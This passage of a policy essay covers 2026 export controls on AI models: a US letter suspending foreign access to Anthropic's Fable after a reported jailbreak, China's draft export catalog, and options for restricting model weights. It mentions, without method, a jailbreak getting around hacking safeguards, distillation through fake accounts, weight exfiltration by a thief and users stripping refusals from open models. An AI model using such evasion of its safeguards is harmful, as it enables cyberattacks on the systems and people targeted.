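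The government acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single exporter that it needs a license for something the general rules allow without one. According to the legal website Just Security, the Commerce Department usually sends such letters to stop sales to particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and does not publish them. Just Security considered the power familiar but the order unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown stressed in a client note, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the government had for the first time controlled access to a model as well as the model itself, which left cloud companies unsure what else might need a license.

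### The reported reason, and the objections

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable's safeguards were supposed to limit its help with certain hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the concerns came from reviewers at the NSA and executives at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It said the official grounds were national security and the risk of diversion, the export-law term for goods ending up with someone the government did not approve.

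Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written explanation. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), a report in the trade publication Defense Mirror, the company suggested the order was based on a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted Congress to set out a process for doing so.

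Officials had good reason to move quickly if they believed the jailbreak worked. Fable was already on public sale, and anyone who found the same method could have used it that weekend. A letter took effect on the day Lutnick signed it, while a new rule would have taken months. But the government has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaw was.

Excluding foreigners in particular is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and the order shut out researchers in allied countries. The department probably targeted foreigners because export law was the power it had. The ban also cut off American customers, because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from foreign ones. There is no evidence that Lutnick intended the domestic shutdown, but like the weakening of American software in the 1990s, it shows that an export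 rule can affect a company's home market as much as its foreign one.

The final terms are also consistent with Anthropic's view that the problem could be fixed. The department lifted the requirement entirely after 18 days, and the models came back with more safeguards. The pressure may have sped up those safeguards, or Anthropic might have added them anyway while keeping the service open.

### Controlling a service and controlling a file

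When a customer in Lisbon asks Fable a question, her text goes to a data center and the answer comes back, but the weights stay there. The 1990s rules covered encryption programs but not the messages people encrypted with them. The June order went further by requiring a license for foreigners to use the model, wherever it was running.

A government can enforce such an order far more easily than a rule about files. Anthropic cut off every user within hours, but nobody could have switched off the foreign copies of PGP. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights instead of selling access, the letter of 12 June would have come too late to stop people who had already downloaded them from using the model.

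An order restricting a service is also easy to reverse. Anthropic's customers regained access to the same models on 1 July, whereas the weak encryption that companies built into web software in the 1990s was still causing security problems in 2016.

On the other hand, controlling a service means checking who its users are, and the checks are weak. The Chinese companies accused of distilling American models had allegedly got past such checks with fake accounts and resellers. A rule limited to foreigners would have had the same problem, even if Anthropic had known how to apply it. Turning the models off for everyone avoided this problem but also cut off legitimate customers. The order also did nothing to stop foreigners from using open-weight models, though these were weaker at hacking.

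### China's Announcement No. 48

In June 2026, Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's newsletter article *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, which was written before any draft appeared. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

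On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Officials have revised the catalog several times since 2001.

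The draft would ban exports of prohibited technologies and require a license to export restricted ones. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also includes the core technology of models trained on the state's key sensitive data and of agents that serve the military or critical infrastructure. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities is only restricted.

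The limits on frontier models apply to any model that passes at least one of three thresholds. One is a size of 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Using several thresholds makes the rule harder to avoid, because a model kept under the size limit could still pass another threshold.

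The ministry also explained which ways of selling a model abroad would count as exports. Its test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, as two reporters for the state news agency Xinhua explained (Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a restricted model and customers in Indonesia:

| How the company supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
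|---|---|
| Customers use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Not an export of the model |
| Customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | Not an export of the model |
| The company installs it on its own cloud servers in Indonesia | License, with near-automatic approval |
| The company installs it on a customer's servers in Indonesia | License |
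| The company publishes the weights for the first time | License, with near-automatic approval |
| Anyone can already download the weights | No control |

The first row is the opposite of what the United States did in June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also noted that the restrictions would not cover API access. A Chinese company could keep selling a restricted model's answers worldwide, as long as the model stayed in China or on the company's approved servers abroad. This suits companies that want foreign customers, and it lets them cut off a customer later.

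### Registration already in force

The license requirement was still only a proposal, but a registration duty applied from the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalog takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on a ministry website. The duty covers selling the ownership of a technology, licensing it for use abroad, and selling a foreign buyer the Chinese company that owns or controls it. It also covers deals that were under way but unfinished on 16 October. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

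An exporter must name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. China's commerce ministry told reporters that it wanted to learn the level of demand and guard against risk, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The US encryption rules had given American officials similar information. China is collecting this information before deciding how strict to make its limits.

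Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration duty was in force. The announcement does not list open release among the cases that require registration. A public license that lets foreigners use the weights might count as licensing a technology for use abroad, but the exclusion for public technology suggests that it does not. The draft did not stop the release, whether or not Moonshot registered.

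The comment period ran until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), published on 2 November, still described the controls as proposed. The registration duty has no end date of its own, so it continues until the ministries put a final catalog into effect.

### What China wants to protect

The ministry gave security as its main reason. It warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that generates malicious code to attack power networks, defense systems or government offices. It also said the revision was not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times put more weight on keeping core technologies from leaving the country, now that China both imports and exports technology.

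The second reason explains more of the draft. A limit based on a model's size applies whether or not the model is good at hacking. The licensing terms fit a concern for commercial secrets better than a fear of misuse. A company needs an ordinary license to install a restricted model on one Indonesian customer's servers, but it can get near-automatic approval to publish the same weights for everyone, including the hostile groups the ministry described. Publication at least helps Chinese models spread, and the ministry said it wanted to support open-source AI. But the ban on malicious-code tools fits the security reason well.

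### How these rules compare with the encryption controls

The 1990s rules covered a type of product, and the newer measures differ in how they pick out what is dangerous:

| | Encryption before 1997 | Diffusion Framework, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Products that keep messages secret | Closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any foreign access to two named models | Restricted technologies, including models above any of three thresholds |
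| Who decides | State Department, largely on the NSA's advice | BIS, under a published rule | Commerce secretary, by letter | MOFCOM and the science ministry |
| What happens after publication | Books are exempt, but free software is not | Weights are exempt | Did not arise, as the weights were secret | Weights are exempt, but a first release needs a license |
| Outcome | Replaced in stages, 1996 to 2000 | Dropped before companies had to comply | Withdrawn after 18 days | Still a draft on 2 November, with registration in force |

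A numerical limit makes it clear which companies are covered, but it goes out of date, as the 40-bit limit did. A fixed limit on training operations would become stricter over time and begin to cover ordinary models, because each year more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. BIS dealt with this by exempting closed models that open ones had overtaken. The Chinese ministry promised to take outdated technologies off its list, which leaves the timing to officials.

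The June order set no limit that a company could design a model to meet, which made it closer to the State Department's case-by-case rulings on mass-market software before the 1992 agreement. Encryption exporters could apply for a ruling before selling a product, but Anthropic learned that it needed a license after the public was already using Fable. The other two measures were more open. BIS published its rule and asked for comments, and MOFCOM published its draft and said it had consulted the main companies beforehand.

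The treatment of published material has changed most. American export regulations have long exempted information and software that anyone can get without restriction. The Commerce Department excluded encryption software from that exemption in December 1996, but BIS did not exclude model weights in 2025, so an American company can publish a model of any size without asking the bureau. The June letter could not have restricted a published model, because an is-informed letter adds a license requirement only to things the regulations cover.

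The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot recall a file after people have copied it. This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but a weaker reason not to control a developer's decision to publish, since until then only the developer has the file. Under China's draft, officials would have no say over Kimi K3, which is already public, but a company with a new restricted model would have to file for a license before releasing it. Approval would be almost immediate under the current proposal. The January 2000 US rule for encryption source code required notice but not approval.

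## Which limits on model weights could hold?

Limits are most likely to hold while only the developer has the weights, because there are no outside copies to recall. A company can guard the weights against theft or delay their release, and a government can require a license to publish them. After publication, governments can still regulate the companies that host models and the chips that run them, but such limits will stop fewer people as running a model gets cheaper. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at the right "chokepoints".

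| Proposal | Who has the weights at that point | Closest parallel in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Guard unreleased weights | The developer | The NSA's secret Skipjack cipher |
| Delay or stage release | The developer and chosen partners | Freeing sales to banks before the public |
| License publication | The developer | Licenses for encryption source code |
| Act on hosts and cloud services | Anyone who has downloaded them | MIT's restricted PGP server |
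| Control chips | Anyone who has downloaded them | Controls on encryption hardware |
| US-China agreement | Depends on its terms | The Wassenaar Arrangement |
| Accept the spread and strengthen defenses | Anyone | The rules of January 2000 |

### Guarding weights that nobody has released

Protecting secret weights requires no foreign cooperation, and developers already want to do it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington research group, reported that companies with closed models were spending heavily to prevent the theft or export of their weights. One reason is that a company can monitor how customers use a model on the company's servers, but not how anyone uses a copy elsewhere.

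The size of a weight file makes it easier to protect. Suppose a group of servers sends customers 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, or about 40 kilobytes at four bytes each. If the company capped the servers' outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 15 months to send out a file as large as Kimi K3's. Open-weight models would probably have caught up with the stolen model long before then.

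The cap would not stop an employee with physical access from taking the weights, since 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive. The company's researchers also need to move weights between machines, which creates more copies to protect. Even if the weights were perfectly secure, competitors could still distill the model by training their own on its answers.

The collapse of encryption controls does not count against this proposal, because the government was trying to restrict methods that anyone could look up. Whether a secret cipher stayed secret depended on who had it. RC2 leaked, apparently because someone reverse-engineered the software that contained it. Skipjack was sealed inside chips and stayed secret until the NSA published it in 1998.

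### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to people who defend important systems, then to paying customers, and only later, if at all, as downloadable weights. Anthropic did part of this when it offered Mythos 5 to only a few customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, favors tying each stage of release to demonstrated safety instead of choosing between fully open and fully closed models. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), a law article that Rozenshtein co-wrote, argues for the related idea of "differential openness", in which a developer decides separately how open to make each component of an AI system.

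In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the main reason for a delay. He argues that if attackers and defenders get a model at the same time, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching, so defenders need a better model first. He was answering a view, reported by Politico, that the best protection against a bad person with a dangerous model is a good person with the same model.

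The history of web encryption supports him. Many servers were still vulnerable to the DROWN attack almost four weeks after researchers announced it, so a few weeks' warning would have been useful.

Competitors limit how long a delay stays useful. If a company holds back a model for six months but another publishes a comparable one after three, defenders get only three months' protection. A developer that delays also loses customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 64 days when it came out, and a 90-day wait would have widened the gap to 154 days. Buyers who wanted to run a model themselves could have gone to a company that didn't wait.

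The encryption controls were mainly a way to delay the spread of strong encryption. They had some success because many of the NSA's targets used whatever software was convenient. Delaying a model's release, by contrast, has to hold back the few people who would take the trouble to attack with it, and in the 1990s people like that could get PGP despite the controls.

### Requiring a license to publish

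Requiring a license to publish a model's weights would let officials test the model while its developer still had the only copy. Testing doesn't have to take long. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot released the weights.

China has come closest to such a system. On 22 October 2026, an account affiliated with state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The registration duty was then six days old. The report suggests that officials apply the duty to open releases, although the announcement of 16 October did not list them. The speed also suggests that officials learn who is releasing what but have little time to examine a model.

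American writers disagree about how far a license should go. A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are. It adds that export controls do little about domestic misuse, and it favors judging models one by one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from rules that make developers reduce foreseeable risks. Both positions are compatible with denying licenses only to the most dangerous models.

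One weakness of a license is that it cannot stop developers in other countries, just as US export controls did not stop Eric Young from rewriting Netscape's encryption in Australia. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model was almost three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. An American license would therefore mostly restrict models weaker than those Chinese companies already publish.

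A license would also be easier to enforce for model weights than it was for PGP. Training a leading model takes a well-funded company, so a government would know whom to regulate. Netscape obeyed the export rules because it had a business to lose, while the people who posted PGP were individuals giving it away.

### Banning foreign weights

In 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation. Such a restriction would limit what Americans could receive, whereas the encryption controls let them import any program.

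*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. Whether a ban could be implemented depends on whom it covers. A government could forbid cloud companies from offering Kimi K3, or banks from using it, and most would comply. Forbidding individuals from downloading it would mean policing a file available on servers worldwide.

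A July 2026 article in Lawfare argues against an outright ban on Chinese models. American companies choose them because they are cheaper, can run on a company's own hardware, and have proved useful in cyber defense. The article quotes one company that used an open-weight model against an intruder and did in hours what usually takes days. A ban would take that tool away from law-abiding companies, while intruders could keep using it.

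Gomes made a broader objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, that closure makes misuse harder to see. Someone who can no longer rent a model from an American cloud company may run it on a private machine, where nobody can see how it is used. This is convincing for smaller models but less so for the largest ones, because most people cannot afford the hardware to run them.

### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

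If weights are speech, a US requirement to get a license before publishing them would be a prior restraint, open to the arguments Bernstein used against the encryption rules. No court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. The appeals court decisions for Bernstein and Junger concerned source code, and the judges relied on the fact that programmers read it.

After civil society groups warned the Commerce Department that export controls on model weights might be unconstitutional, Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 article against First Amendment protection for weights. He printed a toy model's source code beside its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not find any meaning in the numbers. He concluded that people use weights mainly to instruct machines, not to communicate with one another.

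He distinguished weights from scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, which is also unreadable but may still deserve protection. Seismograph data describes the world, he argued, while the main use of weights is to make a computer produce answers. He allowed for two exceptions. First, a restriction that stopped people from using models at all might violate their rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. But most people use models through the cloud and do not need the weights. Second, the First Amendment would apply if somebody published weights as a protest, as activists did when they wore encryption code on T-shirts, but the government could still win under the test Judge Richey had used against Karn.

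Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that a law against sending dangerous weights would target what the weights do, not what they express. They noted that courts had repeatedly upheld laws that target function even for source code, which is much more expressive than weights.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024), a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, disagrees that weights are instructions. He argues that the algorithms that do the calculating are instructions, so courts can be fairly lenient about laws that restrict them. The weights they calculate with are data, which in a language model encode a huge collection of human writing. He therefore thinks laws restricting weights should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

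Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media in which the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the compiling. He argues that engineers make similar choices when they select and weight the text that trains a model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. As for weights being unreadable, he points out that nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either, and that the First Amendment protects music even though it has no literal meaning.

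Paradis has a good answer to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form. But a CD-ROM plays back what a particular person recorded, while a model writes whatever its user asks for. In this respect, model weights are more like Orin Kerr's padlock, which conveys information about itself but is mainly for use. The Fox News example shows why a law that targets models for their politics should face strict scrutiny, but not that a law against models that can break into power stations should face the same test.

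The choice of legal standard matters most for rules based on model size. China's draft covers any model with 2 trillion parameters, however harmless. Under strict scrutiny, an American rule like that would probably fail unless the government could show why it did not test for dangerous abilities directly. A rule based on such tests would have a better chance under either standard.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on a right to receive information, which would matter most for a ban on Chinese models. Moonshot, in Beijing, could not claim First Amendment rights, but its American users might. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. Applying that case to weights raises the same unsettled question, whether a file of weights is enough like a pamphlet.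 Trevino and Nikolich also ask whether trained parameters count as protected expression in *Securing the Weights* (2026). Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that the court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The cases now before the courts may not settle this question. The Eighth Circuit, for example, is reviewing a Minnesota law on AI tools that make fake nude images. The case may decide what state of mind makes an AI company liable, according to Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*.

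### Building the safeguards in anyway

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The Supreme Court's safeguards for licensing speech, which the Ninth Circuit applied to the encryption rules, suggest that such protections would include clear criteria for refusing a license, a short deadline for the decision, and quick review by a judge in which the government has to prove its case.

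The June 2026 order to Anthropic had none of these features. The current export statute also exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A license of the kind Vagle describes would therefore probably need a new act of Congress.

The proposal faces two objections. Officials who discover a dangerous flaw may not have time for a hearing, though a law could let them act first and justify themselves to a judge within days. More seriously, if a court decided that weights were fully protected speech, good procedure might not be enough, and the government might still have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. But a law with safeguards would be stronger than one without them under any ruling, and developers would benefit from clear rules even if weights turned out not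 to be speech.

### Acting on hosts, cloud services and chips

Once a company has published its weights, a government can still try to make them harder to find. Hugging Face hosts most open-weight models, so an order to remove one would inconvenience casual users. The encryption experience counts most directly against this step, because MIT's barriers to foreign downloads did not keep PGP off foreign servers. Anyone who already had Kimi K3 could likewise put it back online from another country.

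Cloud services are a better target for controls because the largest models need machines that few people own. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate over export controls pays too much attention to denying access to chips and too little to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring, where AI systems connect to the outside world. A cloud company could check its customers' identities and look for signs of hacking.

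The US government has begun to move in this direction. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access, which means using chips in one place from a computer in another. CNAS described this as a practice of Chinese companies, and Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing it with servers in Thailand.

The legal basis for treating remote use as an export is uncertain. Mayer Brown pointed out that the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The June order, a letter to Anthropic, treated such use as an export. Export law also defines controlled technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. Officials can fix these gaps more easily by publishing a rule than by sending a letter.

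In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the withdrawal of the same order showed how hard it is to restrict one company's service while similar abilities are available elsewhere. This is plausible, but by his account the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and the open-weight models then available were weaker at hacking.

A bigger problem for cloud controls is that an attack can cost very little to run. The British testers estimated that one long attempt at their simulated network attack cost $1.19 with a cheap Chinese model. A cloud company would struggle to spot such a small job from the bill, so it would have to monitor what the job was doing, and many customers would object to that. Cloud companies outside the countries imposing the controls might not monitor jobs at all.

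The failure of the controls on encryption software is little evidence against controls on chips, because somebody has to make and ship every chip, and PGP's users already had all the hardware they needed.

Chip controls weaken as methods improve, because each model needs less computing. A $46 hacking attempt would cost about 16 cents two years later if its price fell as fast as the price of running a model like GPT-3.5 did. Chip controls can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of a large model someone can run, but they can do little to restrict a published model that has become cheap to run.

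### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the companies that matter, because the two countries control most of the computing power behind advanced models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) states that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. By contrast, dozens of countries made encryption products in the 1990s, and many members of the Wassenaar Arrangement applied its limits loosely. That experience is a reason to be wary of vague agreements, but it does not show that a narrow agreement between two governments would fail.

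A promise not to publish certain models would also be easier to check than most arms control promises, because the other side would know about a breach as soon as the weights appeared online. It would be harder to tell whether the government had allowed the release or someone had leaked the weights, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA.

*China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin discussions on AI and to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods. It also reports that Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator now at the Asia Society Policy Institute, warned that China's draft controls showed how fragile the trade truce was and that the United States might retaliate.

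China's own position is unsettled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi encouraged open source at a Shanghai conference in July but also called for security and "controllability". Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interpreted the October draft rules as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for openness.

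A US-Chinese agreement to ban publishing weights would hurt China more, because Chinese companies use open release to win foreign users, while the leading American companies already keep their best weights secret. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. A limited agreement to test models for hacking ability before release would be easier to reach, because hackers can use the same weights to attack either country.

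### Accepting the spread and strengthening defenses

Many companies and researchers would rather let weights spread and prepare for the consequences. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not cede open-weight development to China. Users can easily remove a model's refusals, so a safer model would have to lack the dangerous ability.

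*Model Panic*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, compares open weights with open-source cryptography, which also carries risks. The paper raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only who can use it easily. In the 1990s, limiting easy access to encryption helped the NSA by keeping most ordinary traffic readable. Limiting easy access to hacking tools helps less, because one determined attacker can do serious damage.

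The encryption case is the best precedent for accepting the spread of model weights. The government lifted export controls on nearly all encryption in 2000, and the agencies looked for other ways to get information. But encryption protected its users as soon as they installed it. A model that finds a software flaw protects nobody until somebody has written a repair and users have installed it. Before they install it, attackers can use a model to turn the repair into an attack, as the GLM 5.3 test on Firefox showed.

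Faster automatic updates would shorten that interval, and so would giving the maintainers of widely used software early access to the best models. Both would help even if every attempt to limit weights failed. They would not protect machines that nobody maintains, such as the servers that still accepted 1990s export encryption in 2016.
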